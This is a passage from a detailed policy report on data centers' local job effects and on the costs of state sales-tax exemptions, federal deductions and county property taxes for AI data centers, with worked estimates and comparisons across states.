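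Either way, the effect on electricity prices almost disappeared in comparisons within states. It may come from differences between states, some of which have both expensive power and many data centers. The revised version by Alvarez and colleagues finds that electricity prices rise, but later than house prices. That rise is some evidence against the causal study that found lower residential electricity prices, although Alvarez and colleagues measured the average price for all customers, including businesses. Their revised version also finds that public water systems withdraw more water.

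### The Texas study

Michael Hicks, an economist at Ball State University, reached the most pessimistic conclusion in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*. He used quarterly employment records from 2000 to 2024 for all 254 Texas counties, along with the state's list of data centers that receive tax incentives. He compared the change in employment after a data center opened with the change over the same period in counties without one. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if employment was growing at the same rate in both groups beforehand.

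Hicks found no statistically significant effect on the information sector or on any of the narrower industries that include data centers. The only clear gain was in nonresidential building, which added about 195 jobs for each new data center. Hicks disregarded the estimate for construction as a whole because the counties had already been growing at different rates. In a commentary for Ball State's Center for Business and Economic Research, Hicks wrote that data centers had no measurable effect on employment, with the possible exception of large ones.

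In the journal version of *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets: Evidence from the Texas Experience*, published in November 2026, Hicks, Boyce and colleagues found a short-term rise in construction and a brief increase in technology employment before the data centers began operating, but no lasting gain. They also concluded that even large data centers do not attract clusters of technology companies.

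The estimates from Hicks and from Bahar and Wright are now close, although their conclusions appear to contradict each other. In the preliminary study, Hicks estimated 153 extra data-processing jobs per data center, while Bahar and Wright estimated 100 to 200 jobs per county. Hicks treated the 153 as zero because it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A gain of 150 jobs would be hard to detect in a place like Dallas County, which has well over a million jobs, so a study of Texas would probably find "no measurable effect" whether or not the jobs were real.

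Hicks also makes the stronger claim that new data center jobs replace other information jobs in the same county. Nationally, data processing has gained 256,000 jobs since 2010 while wired telecommunications has lost 294,000, and some of these may be the same workers reclassified under a new industry code. This is plausible nationally but less convincing for a single county, because failing to find 150 extra jobs in a large, noisy sector does not show that 150 others disappeared. Reclassification should also make telecommunications employment shrink, but Bahar and Wright found that it grew around hyperscale sites.

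The studies differ more on construction. In the May version of Bahar and Wright, construction employment was still rising six years after the first opening, while in Texas the increase was brief. About half of Bahar and Wright's counties later got more large data centers, so builders there may have had more to build. A researcher interviewed in KERA News' *Are data centers actually going to help the economy?* (2026) also described an effect that grows over time, with about 1 percent more jobs in the first three years.

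### Gigawatt campuses in rural counties

These studies provide little direct evidence about the largest AI projects. Bahar and Wright's employment data end in 2024, so their estimates for six years after opening cover only data centers that opened by 2018. The MIT study covers years through 2023, and the May version of Alvarez and colleagues' paper covers years through 2020. Bahar and Wright describe a typical hyperscale campus as drawing 100 to 500 MW. Meta plans about ten times that in Richland Parish, Louisiana.

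The evidence on rural counties conflicts. Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng found that employment rises by about 3.5 percent on average when a data center opens, according to Georgia Tech. But *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) says in its headline that rural economies barely notice. Bahar and Wright's May version found the opposite, with gains of 5.6 percent in rural counties and 3.3 percent in urban ones.

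Much of the conflict may come from how "rural" is defined. Bahar and Wright called a data center county rural if it had fewer private jobs than the median data center county in their study, which had roughly 105,000. A county with 80,000 private jobs would count as rural, but it probably contains a fair-sized city. Yue and Zeng's finding is the better guide to a place like Richland Parish, which has about 20,000 residents.

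The MIT study's ratio of jobs per megawatt can't be applied to the parish either. At that ratio, a 4,500 MW campus would bring more than 12,000 jobs, over half the parish's population. The 500 or more permanent jobs that Meta promised are a better starting point. If the ratio of off-site to on-site jobs were the same as in the MIT study, there would be another 100 to 350 jobs outside the campus. Many of those would probably be in larger towns nearby, because a small parish has few companies that can repair industrial cooling systems.

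A technology cluster is also less likely to form around an AI training campus. Hicks and colleagues point out that training can run far from the people who use the results, so other companies gain little by moving near the campus.

Although 500 jobs is few for a $50 billion investment, it would be a big change for Richland Parish. If the parish has about 5,000 private jobs, a guess based on its population, the campus would add 10 percent, about twice the average gain that Bahar and Wright estimated in May. Some of the workers would commute from elsewhere, but the parish could still do well.

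Construction would be a much bigger shock. Under the same guess, a peak of 5,000 construction workers would equal the parish's entire private workforce, and most of those construction workers would leave within a few years. The older studies average over larger counties, where a building project is a small part of the economy, so they can't show how a boom and bust this large affects rents or local businesses.

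## How tax breaks on computer equipment work and what they cost

Most states give up tax revenue to attract data centers, and the biggest state subsidy is usually an exemption from sales tax on servers and related equipment. In Virginia, companies reported saving $1.94 billion through this exemption in fiscal year 2025, about $207,000 for each person they employed directly.

### How a company gets the exemption in Virginia

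Sellers collect sales tax as a percentage of the purchase price. A use tax applies the same rate to goods a buyer brings in from another state, so a company can't avoid the tax by ordering servers elsewhere. In Loudoun County, which has the most data centers in Virginia, the combined state, regional and local rate is 6 percent.

A data center company must sign an agreement with the state's economic development agency before it can buy equipment tax-free. It normally has to invest at least $150 million and create 50 jobs that pay at least one and a half times the local average wage. In economically distressed areas, the minimums drop to $70 million and 10 jobs. A colocation company's agreement also covers its tenants, so a bank that rents space for its own servers can buy them tax-free.

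The $150 million investment requirement is now low compared with the cost of a large AI data center. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that cost at about $44 million per megawatt of server power, so $150 million would pay for less than 4 MW. The job requirement is harder to meet because a typical Virginia building has only about 50 full-time workers. However, one agreement can cover several buildings in the same locality.

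Virginia's exemption covers servers, routers, chillers, backup generators and the software that comes with the equipment, according to the state Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). It does not cover software that a company buys separately, or general building improvements. *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025), a report for the subsidy watchdog Good Jobs First, found that state programs typically cover construction materials too, and that Texas also exempts electricity.

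Once the agreement is in place, the company buys what it needs and reports its jobs, wages, investment and tax savings to the state every year. Louisiana offers a rebate instead. ITEP, a tax policy research group, notes that nobody will know how much Meta's rebate will cost until the company applies for it, because legislators created the program in 2024 without an official cost estimate.

The requirements for these tax breaks differ widely by state. Hong (2026) reports in *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* that Texas requires an investment of at least $200 million, Maine sets a minimum floor area and New York has no minimum investment. Only a few states require a certain number of jobs.

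Virginia's exemption runs until 2035. A company can keep it until 2040 if it invests $35 billion and creates 1,000 jobs, or until 2050 if it invests $100 billion and creates 2,500. The basic requirement works out to one job for every $3 million invested, while the extensions require only one for every $35 million to $40 million. Virginia's legislators therefore seem to have expected what the senators argue, that very large investments would bring few jobs.

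Other programs last even longer. LeRoy and Tarczynska counted six states where the exemption has no end date, and Indiana's can last 50 years, according to Garofalo's *How to Rein in Big Tech's Secret Data Center Deals* (2025). As of April 2025, no state capped a single company's savings or the program's total cost.

### Why new chips renew the benefit

Virginia's exemption also applies to equipment that replaces or upgrades a company's original purchases. The state's tax department treats five years as the usual replacement cycle, though it says more companies are keeping equipment longer. Hong reports that the strain of AI computing can shorten equipment's life to three years.

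If a data center opens with $1 billion of servers in a place with a 6 percent sales tax, the exemption saves the company $60 million at the start and again each time it replaces the servers. If it replaced them every five years at constant prices, it would buy four sets in 20 years and save $240 million. Replacing them every three years would raise the average annual saving by two-thirds.

Replacing equipment can become a large annual expense. The Tax Foundation, a research group that generally favors lower taxes, found that a $5 billion data center could easily spend more than $1 billion a year on machinery and equipment, according to Hong. A 6 percent sales tax on that spending would come to at least $60 million a year.

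### How property tax abatements differ

A property tax is an annual tax on the value of land, buildings and, in some states, equipment. Local governments usually collect it. An abatement reduces or cancels the tax for a number of years. A company can receive a sales tax exemption from the state and still pay full property tax to the county.

This generally happens in Virginia, where counties tax the computers inside data centers. Data centers provide 40 percent of Loudoun County's tax revenue, according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Tax Break Under Fire*. A data center can therefore be expensive for the state but very profitable for the county, which helps explain why state and local officials sometimes disagree about the same project.

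Sales tax and property tax on equipment can raise about the same amount. Suppose a company buys $100 million of servers, and the county charges a property tax of 4 percent a year on their assessed value. If the county assesses them at 50 percent of their cost in the first year, then 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, it collects $6 million over five years. A 6 percent sales tax would also raise $6 million, but all at once. A company with both a sales tax exemption and a full property tax abatement would pay neither.

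Property tax abatements matter most in states like Oregon, which has no sales tax. Garofalo lists $1 billion in tax incentives for five Amazon data centers in Morrow County and $687.6 million in local abatements for a Meta data center in El Paso, Texas. His comparison of the Morrow County deal with 11 years of the county's budget is misleading, because the county gives up the money over many years and would not have had most of it without the data centers.

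Counties can also lose sales tax revenue without having any say. When a state exempts a data center from sales tax, it usually waives the local share along with its own. LeRoy and Tarczynska report that Georgia's localities lost $136 million this way in 2025, nearly half of the exemption's total cost.

### The tax on a gigawatt of chips

The basic formula is:

forgone revenue = spending on exempt equipment × sales tax rate

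Companies in Virginia reported $33.2 billion of tax-exempt purchases in fiscal 2025 and $1.94 billion in savings, which implies an average tax rate of 5.85 percent. That is consistent with the state's sales tax rates, which are 5.3 percent in much of the state and 6 percent in Northern Virginia. The state did not independently check the companies' figures.

The senators' figure of 39 percent for GPUs' share of the cost appears to come from Bernstein, an investment research firm. Bernstein put the total cost at $35 billion per gigawatt, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com article. The GPUs for a one-gigawatt site would cost $13.65 billion, and a 6 percent tax on them would come to $819 million. If the site employed 1,000 people, as the senators' ratio implies, the exemption would be worth $819,000 per job before the company replaced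 any chips.

Bernstein's total is probably too low for new sites. Epoch AI estimates the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computer hardware. The manufacturer Foxconn estimates that a site with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips could cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. A one-gigawatt site would need about 3,557 racks at roughly $9.1 million each, or $32.4 billion for the racks.

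| Site cost per GW | Equipment counted | Equipment cost | Tax at 6% | Tax per job at 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $35 billion (Bernstein) | GPUs only, 39% | $13.65 billion | $819 million | $819,000 |
| $44 billion (Epoch AI) | GPUs only, assuming 39% | $17.2 billion | $1.03 billion | $1.03 million |
| $44 billion (Epoch AI) | all computer hardware | $30 billion | $1.8 billion | $1.8 million |
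| $47 billion (Digital Citizen) | all server racks | $32.4 billion | $1.94 billion | $1.94 million |

The estimate depends more on which equipment is counted than on the cost of the site. GPUs are only part of what a state exempts, and in Virginia exempt purchases made up 68 percent of the companies' total investment in fiscal 2025. That percentage may be high for a new site because it includes replacement servers for existing buildings. Still, it suggests that the senators' method counts little more than half of the benefit.

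Epoch AI's figure also depends on what the 1 GW covers. If it is the site's total power, including cooling, less power is left for servers and the cost falls to around $30 billion. The hardware would then cost about $20 billion, and the exemption would be worth about $1.2 billion.

The number of jobs is the weakest part of the calculation, since a 1 GW campus would probably employ a few hundred people rather than 1,000. With 300 workers, a $1.8 billion exemption would come to $6 million per job. Bernstein's own staffing figure, as reported by Investing.com, is 8 to 10 people for a 20 GW complex, which is so low that "20 GW" may be an error for 20 MW.

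Louisiana might forgo roughly $1.7 billion in tax on Meta's $50 billion Hyperion site, or $3.3 million for each of the 500 jobs Meta promised. This estimate assumes that two-thirds of the money goes to eligible equipment, which the state would otherwise tax at 5 percent.

These sums are large for a state, but less so for the company. In a separate model of a 1 GW site, Epoch AI estimates that owning and running it costs about $8.5 billion a year. The model assumes no sales tax because most states exempt the equipment. A $1.8 billion tax, spread over the life of the hardware, would add around $430 million a year, or 5 percent.

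### What states say they are losing

In September 2026, Hong reported that 36 states offered tax incentives for data centers. Good Jobs First, quoted in beSpacific's *Cloudy Data, Costly Deals*, counts at least 36 that exempt data center purchases from sales and use taxes. News From The States, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, puts the number at 38, which may include states with other kinds of tax incentives. The number has grown since April 2025, when LeRoy and Tarczynska counted 32.

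They also found ten states that were each losing more than $100 million a year. The table uses their figures except for Virginia, where the tax department has published a newer one.

| State | Forgone revenue | Year | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | $1,941 million | 2025 | state and local sales tax |
| Texas | $1,016 million | 2025 | sales tax, including on electricity |
| Illinois | $371 million | 2023 | state and local taxes |
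| Georgia | $296 million | 2025 | state and local sales tax |
| Iowa | $151 million | 2020 | sales and property tax |
| Nevada | $140 million | 2024 | sales and property tax |
| Ohio | $127 million | 2025 | sales tax |
| Minnesota | $114 million | 2025 | sales tax |
| Washington | $112 million | 2025 | state and local sales tax |
| Tennessee | $104 million | 2025 | state and local sales tax |

Together these come to almost $4.4 billion. The national total must be higher, because some of the figures are old and 12 of the 32 states published none. The figures are also hard to compare, because Iowa's predates the AI boom and some states count local taxes while others seem to leave them out.

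Published figures vary even for Virginia. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, puts the program's cost at $1.6 billion a year, about $340 million less than the tax department's total. A 1 percent local tax on $33.2 billion of equipment would raise $332 million, so the lower figure probably leaves out the local share. For fiscal 2024, Virginia's annual financial report gave $733 million, the state's legislative auditor gave about $1 billion, and the companies' own reports totaled $1.29 billion. Local taxes explain only part of that gap.

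Virginia underestimated the cost for years. According to JLARC's *Economic Development Incentives 2025* (2025), earlier estimates ranged from $80 million to $100 million a year, and the figure jumped partly because the state began collecting better data. LeRoy and Tarczynska report that one estimate for fiscal 2022 rose from $81 million to $411 million after a change in method. Some of the increase therefore happened earlier than it appears in the published figures. But better data doesn't explain all of the growth, because the savings companies reported rose 50 percent between fiscal 2024 and 2025 under the same reporting rules.

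The exemption now accounts for most of Virginia's spending on economic development incentives. Axios' *Watchdog* (2025) reports that data centers received $2.7 billion of the $5.2 billion in incentives the state gave businesses from fiscal 2015 to 2024. Five companies received 82 percent of the exemption's savings in 2023, according to a JLARC finding cited by the Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia policy group.

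Texas had to raise its estimate even more. In February 2023, the state comptroller expected the exemption to cost about $130 million in fiscal 2025, but less than two years later the estimate was $1 billion. The comptroller now projects $1.7 billion for 2030. Garofalo describes the $1 billion as the actual cost, although it is a revised forecast. A state can't easily budget for a program that has no cap and depends on how many chips a few companies buy.

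All these figures are based on the assumption that the companies would have bought the same equipment in the same state without the tax breaks. Some of the investment would have gone elsewhere, so the real loss is smaller. The figures also treat sales tax on servers as the norm, even though many states exempt factory machinery from it.

### The subsidy for each job

The most widely repeated figure, $1.95 million per job, comes from a 2016 study by Good Jobs First. Garofalo reports that it is the average for 11 subsidy deals with large tech companies. The calculation, which divides the public cost of the deals by the number of jobs, is easy to check, but the result is ten years old and comes from a small group of deals that may not be typical. It also predates the expensive AI chips that have made exemptions much larger.

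A more basic problem is that the study adds up subsidies over many years but counts each job once, even though a job that lasts 20 years is worth much more than one that lasts a single year. If the deals lasted 20 years on average, $1.95 million per job would be $97,500 per job per year, which is still a lot of money. The calculation also leaves out jobs at suppliers.

Virginia's data allow a better estimate, though it depends heavily on which jobs are counted. Dividing the $1.94 billion that companies saved in fiscal 2025 by the 1,610 jobs they added that year gives $1.2 million per job. That overstates the cost, since much of the equipment went into data centers that already had staff. The state also estimates that data centers supported 22,107 jobs elsewhere in the economy, and including them lowers the cost to about $62,000 per job. That figure is probably too low, because input-output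 models tend to overstate such jobs.

The fairest simple measure is the annual saving divided by all 9,395 direct jobs, because it compares one year of subsidy with one year of work. This gives the $207,000 mentioned above. Jobs added in fiscal 2024 and 2025 paid an average of nearly $120,000, so Virginia and its localities gave up about 1.7 times as much per job as a new employee earned.

Fiscal 2025 may have been unusually expensive. Companies were buying servers for new data centers that were not yet fully staffed, and the cost per job should fall if construction slows and they mostly replace old equipment. But the cost per job was $162,000 in fiscal 2024, when companies bought a third less, so even a slower year is expensive. Judged only on jobs, the exemption is a very poor deal. The better argument for it is that data centers pay other taxes.

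### Federal deductions and Meta's research credits

Data center companies get federal tax breaks in addition to the state exemptions. On September 27, 2026, Warren and fellow Democratic senators Tina Smith of Minnesota and Jeff Merkley of Oregon wrote to Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The senators asked how much each company had deducted for AI and data centers under the 2025 tax law and how it had lobbied before the law passed, according to *AI tax breaks draw Warren probe of Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (Almazora, 2026).

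The law made 100 percent bonus depreciation permanent, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year it starts using it instead of over several years. At the 21 percent federal tax rate, deducting $100 million of servers would cut that year's tax by $21 million. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would cut taxes by $4.2 million a year. The total is the same, but getting the money sooner is worth about $2.2 million at 6 percent interest. That is much less than the $6 million a state gives up when it exempts the same servers from a 6 percent sales tax.

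Tax breaks on equipment can still greatly reduce a company's tax bill in a single year if its spending is growing. Meta's federal income tax fell from $9.6 billion in 2024 to $2.8 billion in 2025, although its profit barely changed. It spent $72 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly data centers and other AI work. Meta will owe some of the avoided tax later, when it has fewer deductions left, but it could postpone that for a long time if its spending keeps growing.

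Meta has also claimed research tax credits, which reduce its tax dollar for dollar and, unlike the savings from faster depreciation, never have to be made up later. *Meta tells the IRS its AI data centres are experiments* (Dina, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that Meta described its AI data centers as "pilot models" to claim a credit worth $3.9 billion in 2025. In mid-October, seven Democratic senators, including Warren, asked Meta to explain the claim by the end of the month. *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta’s tax rate to 2%* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the senators put Meta's research credits at $6.6 billion over three years.

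Not all of the $6.6 billion Meta claimed is for data centers. The senators wrote that "a substantial share" appeared to be. Their letter made no finding of wrongdoing, as Ehsan (2026) points out in *Senators Want to Know Why Meta Claimed $6.6 Billion*. The law limits the credit to work that involves a process of experimentation and excludes land and depreciable property from the supplies a company can claim.

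Ehsan therefore expects the dispute to be mostly about engineers' pay. That may be too narrow, because the senators also asked how much of the credit was for microchips and other computing equipment. Meta says its data centers require real experimentation. This is a fair argument for the engineering behind a new cooling system or network, since nobody had run AI clusters of this size before, but a much weaker one for thousands of identical servers or a building that repeats a design Meta has already used.

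*Meta data center credits draw congressional scrutiny* (Wu, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of House members also scrutinized the credits in October. Meta's 2 percent tax rate for the first nine months of 2026 came mainly from an $8 billion benefit, not from these credits or bonus depreciation. The benefit followed a Treasury change to how the corporate minimum tax treats past research costs. Gioino calculates that the rate would have been about 17 percent without it.

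## Whether the tax breaks attract investment and pay for themselves

A state loses money on a tax exemption only when the company would have built there anyway. The but-for share is the share of subsidized investment that would not have come without the subsidy. Estimates for data centers range from 24 to 90 percent, and the low estimates use better data. If the low estimates are right, the exemptions cost states a lot of money, although the counties that host data centers often profit.

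### How the but-for share changes the cost of a job

Suppose a state exempts data centers from $100 million of sales tax, and they employ 100 people. If all of the investment depended on the exemption, each job cost the state $1 million. If only 12 percent did, the exemption created 12 of the jobs, at $8.3 million each.

Even that calculation treats the whole $100 million as lost. If a data center would otherwise have gone to another state, the state offering the exemption could never have taxed its servers, so exempting them costs it nothing. NetChoice (2020), a technology trade group, made this argument in slides about an Idaho bill. The slides reproduce a fiscal note stating that there would be "no loss of tax revenue" from such businesses. That is correct for data centers that would have gone elsewhere, but the note also rests on the disputed assumption that they would "very likely" do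 so without the exemption.

If *E* is the exemption, *J* the number of jobs and *s* the but-for share, the revenue actually lost per job caused is (1 − *s*)*E* / *sJ*. In the example, that comes to $7.3 million at a share of 12 percent, $2.3 million at 30 percent, $1 million at 50 percent and $111,000 at 90 percent. Whether the tax break is good value therefore depends on the but-for share, which nobody can observe directly.

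### Why the estimates differ so much

In 2018 Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, reviewed 34 estimates for business incentives of all kinds. Hill's *Welcome the Plants, Question the Abatements* (2026), a draft working paper, puts Bartik's central figure at about 12 percent, with a plausible range of 2 to 25 percent. The studies with the least obvious bias produced lower estimates.

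A year later, JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* credited Virginia's exemption with up to 90 percent of the activity at the data centers that used it. This method also came from Bartik, whose scale raises the share of activity credited to an incentive as the incentive grows relative to a business's costs. JLARC estimated that the exemption was worth 21 percent of the data centers' operating costs over 20 years, which corresponds to 90 percent on that scale.

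The 21 percent is probably much too high. The exemption had saved companies about $400 million, and for that to be 21 percent of their operating costs, those costs must have been about $1.9 billion. But the companies had also invested about $11.6 billion in buildings and equipment, which JLARC seems to have left out. The exemption was worth about 3 percent of the combined total, so the scale would presumably give a much lower share.

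JLARC's other evidence was weak. Data center representatives said the exemption decided the choice between similar sites, but their companies benefit from it. Investment rose after Virginia widened the exemption, but cloud computing was growing everywhere. JLARC acknowledged that it could not verify companies' motives or separate the exemption's effect from the industry's growth. Georgia's evaluators nevertheless used JLARC's 90 percent figure in 2022, when they had little data of their own.

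In *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, Justice and Shepherd (2025) used a database of data centers in all 50 states and lowered Georgia's share to 30 percent. Their regression accounts for permanent differences between states, such as climate, and for electricity prices, wages and the supply of workers. In *Tax Expenditure Evaluation* (2025), they estimated Minnesota's share at 50 percent in 2013 and 24 percent in 2024.

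These estimates also have problems. In their Georgia study, Justice and Shepherd inferred data center employment from floor space because they had no national headcounts. States may also adopt exemptions just as companies are becoming interested in those states, which would make the exemptions look more effective than they are. I still trust evidence from 50 states more than a scale applied to one state.

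Bahar and Wright found that incentives equal about 2 percent of construction investment in counties with hyperscale data centers and 62 percent in counties with colocation sites. They argue that power, land and fiber determine where hyperscale companies build. In a July article, they called hyperscale projects "largely investments that would have happened anyway".

That may be true, but the 2 percent figure doesn't prove it. On a $10 billion campus, 2 percent is $200 million, enough to decide between two equally good sites. The 62 percent figure is harder to interpret because a 6 percent sales tax can't equal 62 percent of the spending it applies to. The investment figure may leave out the servers that tenants buy, or the incentives may include large property tax breaks. If subsidies do matter more to colocation companies, states have the most influence over the data centers that bring the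 fewest jobs.

| Source | What it covers | Method | But-for share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartik, 2018 | business incentives in general | review of 34 estimates | about 12% (range 2–25%) |
| JLARC, 2019 | Virginia data centers using the exemption | scale based on the incentive's size relative to operating costs | up to 90% |
| Justice and Shepherd, 2025 | Georgia data centers | regression on data from all states | 30% |
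| Justice and Shepherd, 2025 | Minnesota data centers | model that allows for competing states' exemptions | 50% in 2013, 24% in 2024 |
| Bahar and Wright, 2026 | hyperscale and colocation counties | incentives divided by construction investment | none given (incentives are 2% and 62% of investment) |

### Why data centers may respond more than other businesses

The share for data centers is probably higher than Bartik's 12 percent. Unlike a restaurant, which has to be near its customers, a data center can often serve the same users over fiber from any of several states. It also buys so much equipment that a sales tax exemption is worth far more to it than to most employers.

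Companies usually consider taxes late in choosing a data center site. Bahar and Wright, like Georgia's evaluators, describe companies first ruling out places with too little power or a high risk of natural disasters. The remaining sites are similar, so taxes can then matter a great deal. Industry sources told Justice and Shepherd that an exemption might not "seal the deal" but that the lack of one can "kill the deal".

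When Apple showed more interest in Virginia during its 2009 search for a data center site, North Carolina's legislature quickly passed a tax break worth an estimated $300 million over three decades. Apple chose North Carolina, and Virginia improved its own exemption to compete for later projects.

An exemption loses much of this power once every state on the shortlist has one. This is the most likely reason Minnesota's share fell by half. A state may still lose projects if it is the only one to repeal its exemption, so each state has a reason to keep a tax break that does little for the states as a group. Hill cites the economist Cailin Slattery's estimate that competition over subsidies for firms in general transferred about $40 billion to companies and produced about $13 billion in gains.

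The shortage of power has probably made companies less likely to build data centers elsewhere to avoid a tax than they were at the time of JLARC's study. A $1.8 billion sales tax on a 1 GW site equals about two and a half months of the cost of owning and running the site, based on Epoch AI's estimates. If the site is worth at least what it costs, a company should be willing to pay the tax to get power three months sooner. The tax could still affect the choice between two sites that can supply power on the same day.

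### What states get back

An exemption can bring in other taxes, such as income tax on construction workers' wages. After counting that revenue, the few states that have measured it still lose 52 to 70 cents of every tax dollar they give up, according to the AI Now Institute. Some official evaluations fall well outside that range. JLARC's 2019 study found a loss of 28 cents, while Justice and Shepherd's figures imply losses of 91 cents in Georgia in 2025 and 79 cents in Minnesota in 2024.

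All three evaluations count the whole exemption as lost revenue, including the tax on data centers that would have gone elsewhere without it. Justice and Shepherd acknowledge that a state could never have collected this money. The last column of the table excludes that money.

| State | But-for share | Tax exempted | Other tax gained | Published net result | Net result without tax the state could never have collected |
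|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, yearly average for fiscal 2010–2017 | 90% | $52.2 million | $37.7 million | −$14.5 million | +$32.5 million |
| Georgia, 2025 | 30% | $474.2 million | $41.5 million | −$432.6 million | −$290.4 million |
| Minnesota, 2024 | 24% | $68.7 million | $14.7 million | −$53.9 million | −$37.4 million |

Virginia made money on its exemption if the exemption attracted 90 percent of the investment, but if it attracted only 30 percent, the same data show a loss of about $24 million a year, or 46 cents per dollar. The break-even share is about 56 percent for Virginia and about 77 percent for Georgia. The recent estimates are far below both, so these exemptions very probably lose money for state governments.

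Georgia's losses are also growing. Justice and Shepherd project that the state will forgo $867 million in 2030, up from $474 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is partly estimated because some companies had not filed their annual reports, but it is well above the $296 million that LeRoy and Tarczynska reported for state and local taxes combined.

A tax break can help a state's economy and still lose the state money. Cardinal News' *A state study found that data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd* (2026) reports that more recent JLARC studies rank the data center exemption second among Virginia's incentives, with about $6 of labor income for every dollar exempted. Virginia taxes income at no more than 5.75 percent, so it collects at most about 35 cents of that $6.

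In Georgia, Justice and Shepherd estimate that each dollar of exemption adds $2.86 to the state's economy, compared with $1.32 if the state had collected the dollar and spent it on public services. This favors the exemption, but the $2.86 includes profits that may go to owners in other states. If the exemption caused 30 percent of the jobs that data centers supported in 2025, it accounts for about 10,100 jobs, mostly in construction and at suppliers, while spending the $474 million on schools, health care and other services would have supported about 10,400.

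A 2025 study by the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation was much more favorable, finding that incentives returned $2.10 in state and local taxes for every dollar given up. The study divided about $5.2 billion in taxes from the industry by about $2.5 billion in incentives, so it credited the incentives with every data center in Ohio. If the incentives caused 30 percent of the industry's activity, the return would be 63 cents per dollar.

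The foundation's job estimates are also unstable. It credited data centers with 95,200 Ohio jobs in 2024 but 69,500 in 2025, and its estimate of the industry's contribution to Ohio's economy fell from $11.8 billion to $9.1 billion (The Times Leader, *New data center report draws questions of accuracy, independence*, 2026). The lower figures come from a report released in November (Kasler, *Voters pushed back on data centers*, 2026). The industry was growing, so a change in method probably explains most of the drop.

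Some defenders of the exemptions reject judging them by whether they attract investment or pay for themselves. National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* calls exempting servers ordinary tax treatment, not a subsidy. The economic argument for this is sound, because businesses build a tax on equipment into their prices, and the final product may then be taxed again. But the argument supports an exemption for all businesses better than one that requires a $150 million investment, and it gives no reason to think the exemptions will bring back the lost revenue.

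### How a county can profit while its state loses

Counties generally collect property tax on data centers, while states bear most of the cost of the sales tax exemption. Justice and Shepherd combined four large projects around Atlanta into a typical three-building site worth $2.28 billion, of which $1.81 billion is servers and other electrical equipment. The site would owe $33.6 million a year in local property tax. Local governments would waive about 17 percent of that and collect $27.8 million.

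Georgia's exemption waives the state's 4 percent sales tax on the equipment, which would come to about $72 million. The state loses that money only if the site would have come without the exemption, and in that case the exemption has gained the county nothing. The county gets a large new taxpayer either way, so a county's revenue from data centers is poor evidence that a state's exemption works.

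Data centers still bring in large sums for some local governments. The Fredericksburg Free Press reports that JLARC found the industry provided between 1 and 31 percent of local revenue in five Virginia localities with established data center markets. Loudoun County collected more than $154 million in property tax on computer equipment in fiscal 2018.

Some counties have decided they can tax data centers more. Henrico County, Virginia, which had cut its tax rate to attract data centers, raised it in 2025 from $0.40 to $2.60 per $100 of equipment value, according to the AI Now Institute. Prince William County raised its rate on all businesses' computers from $2.15 to $3.70. If data centers keep expanding in these counties, that will be good evidence that taxes matter less than companies claim.

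Other local governments give up the revenue. According to the AI Now Institute, tax breaks for Amazon cost a school district in Morrow County, Oregon, $18 million in 2024. This is a real loss only if Amazon would have built there without the tax breaks.

### The cost-benefit study of Ohio

Tax revenue doesn't measure pollution, electricity bills or most of what workers gain. Scioto Analysis' *Data Center Policy in Ohio* (2026), published in October, tries to count all three. It estimates that Ohio's data centers produced $77 billion in benefits and $15 billion in costs between 2013 and 2026, a net gain of $62 billion. Wages from about 96,000 new jobs make up $75 billion of the estimated benefits.

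The outlook for 2027 to 2034 is much worse. Under current policy, Scioto Analysis expects a net gain of $2.4 billion, with $1.04 of benefits for every dollar of costs. The costs total $62 billion, including about $41 billion from air pollutants that harm people's health and $16 billion from higher electricity prices. Scioto Analysis assumes that counties get most of their new jobs from their first data centers, so later ones add costs but few jobs.

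The study compares current policy with a ban on new data centers and with three rules that would make new sites generate their own power, using 90, 50 or 10 percent natural gas and renewables for the rest. The ban does better than current policy because Ohio keeps most of the jobs at existing data centers and avoids some of the increase in electricity prices. The rule with 10 percent gas does best. The rule with 90 percent gas has about the same net benefit as the ban but a lower benefit-cost ratio.

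These results depend heavily on the job estimates. Counting wages as a benefit assumes that the workers would otherwise have earned nothing, but many would have had other jobs. The estimate of 96,000 jobs also looks high compared with the more recent studies of county employment. The past net gain would disappear if the true wage benefit were about 17 percent of the estimate. Under current policy, the future gain would disappear if benefits were 4 percent lower than estimated.

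Scioto Analysis may also overestimate the costs. It estimates that Ohio's data centers use as much electricity in 2026 as 5.7 million homes, or about 60 terawatt-hours a year. That is a third of what all US data centers used in 2023, which seems too high for one state. If the electricity estimate is too high, the estimates of pollution and electricity costs probably are too.

Scioto Analysis tested 10,000 combinations of its main assumptions. Under current policy, the median result for 2027 to 2034 was a loss of $6.7 billion. The 90 percent renewables rule was the only option with a net gain in at least 95 percent of the trials, but that result covers 2013 to 2034, including the large past gains.

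None of the study's options repeals the tax exemption. The study counts lost tax revenue as a cost but can't show how many data centers Ohio would lose by taxing their equipment. In a separate Scioto Analysis survey, 10 of 14 economists agreed that the incentives are not an efficient way to stimulate job growth in Ohio, according to The Times Leader's *Ohio economists believe taxpayer-subsidized data centers a bad idea* (2026).

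### What the 2026 repeals may reveal

Several states have begun to limit the exemptions. Sowers' *States consider ending data center tax breaks* (2026) links the new laws to the growing backlash against data centers.

- **Pennsylvania:** The legislature passed a repeal in late June, according to Corbley's *Tax Breaks for Data Centers Are Ending, With More States Revoking Them* (2026).
- **Arizona:** The state budget freezes the exemption through 2029, as Priest (2026), in *Data centers dominated 2026 session*, reports.
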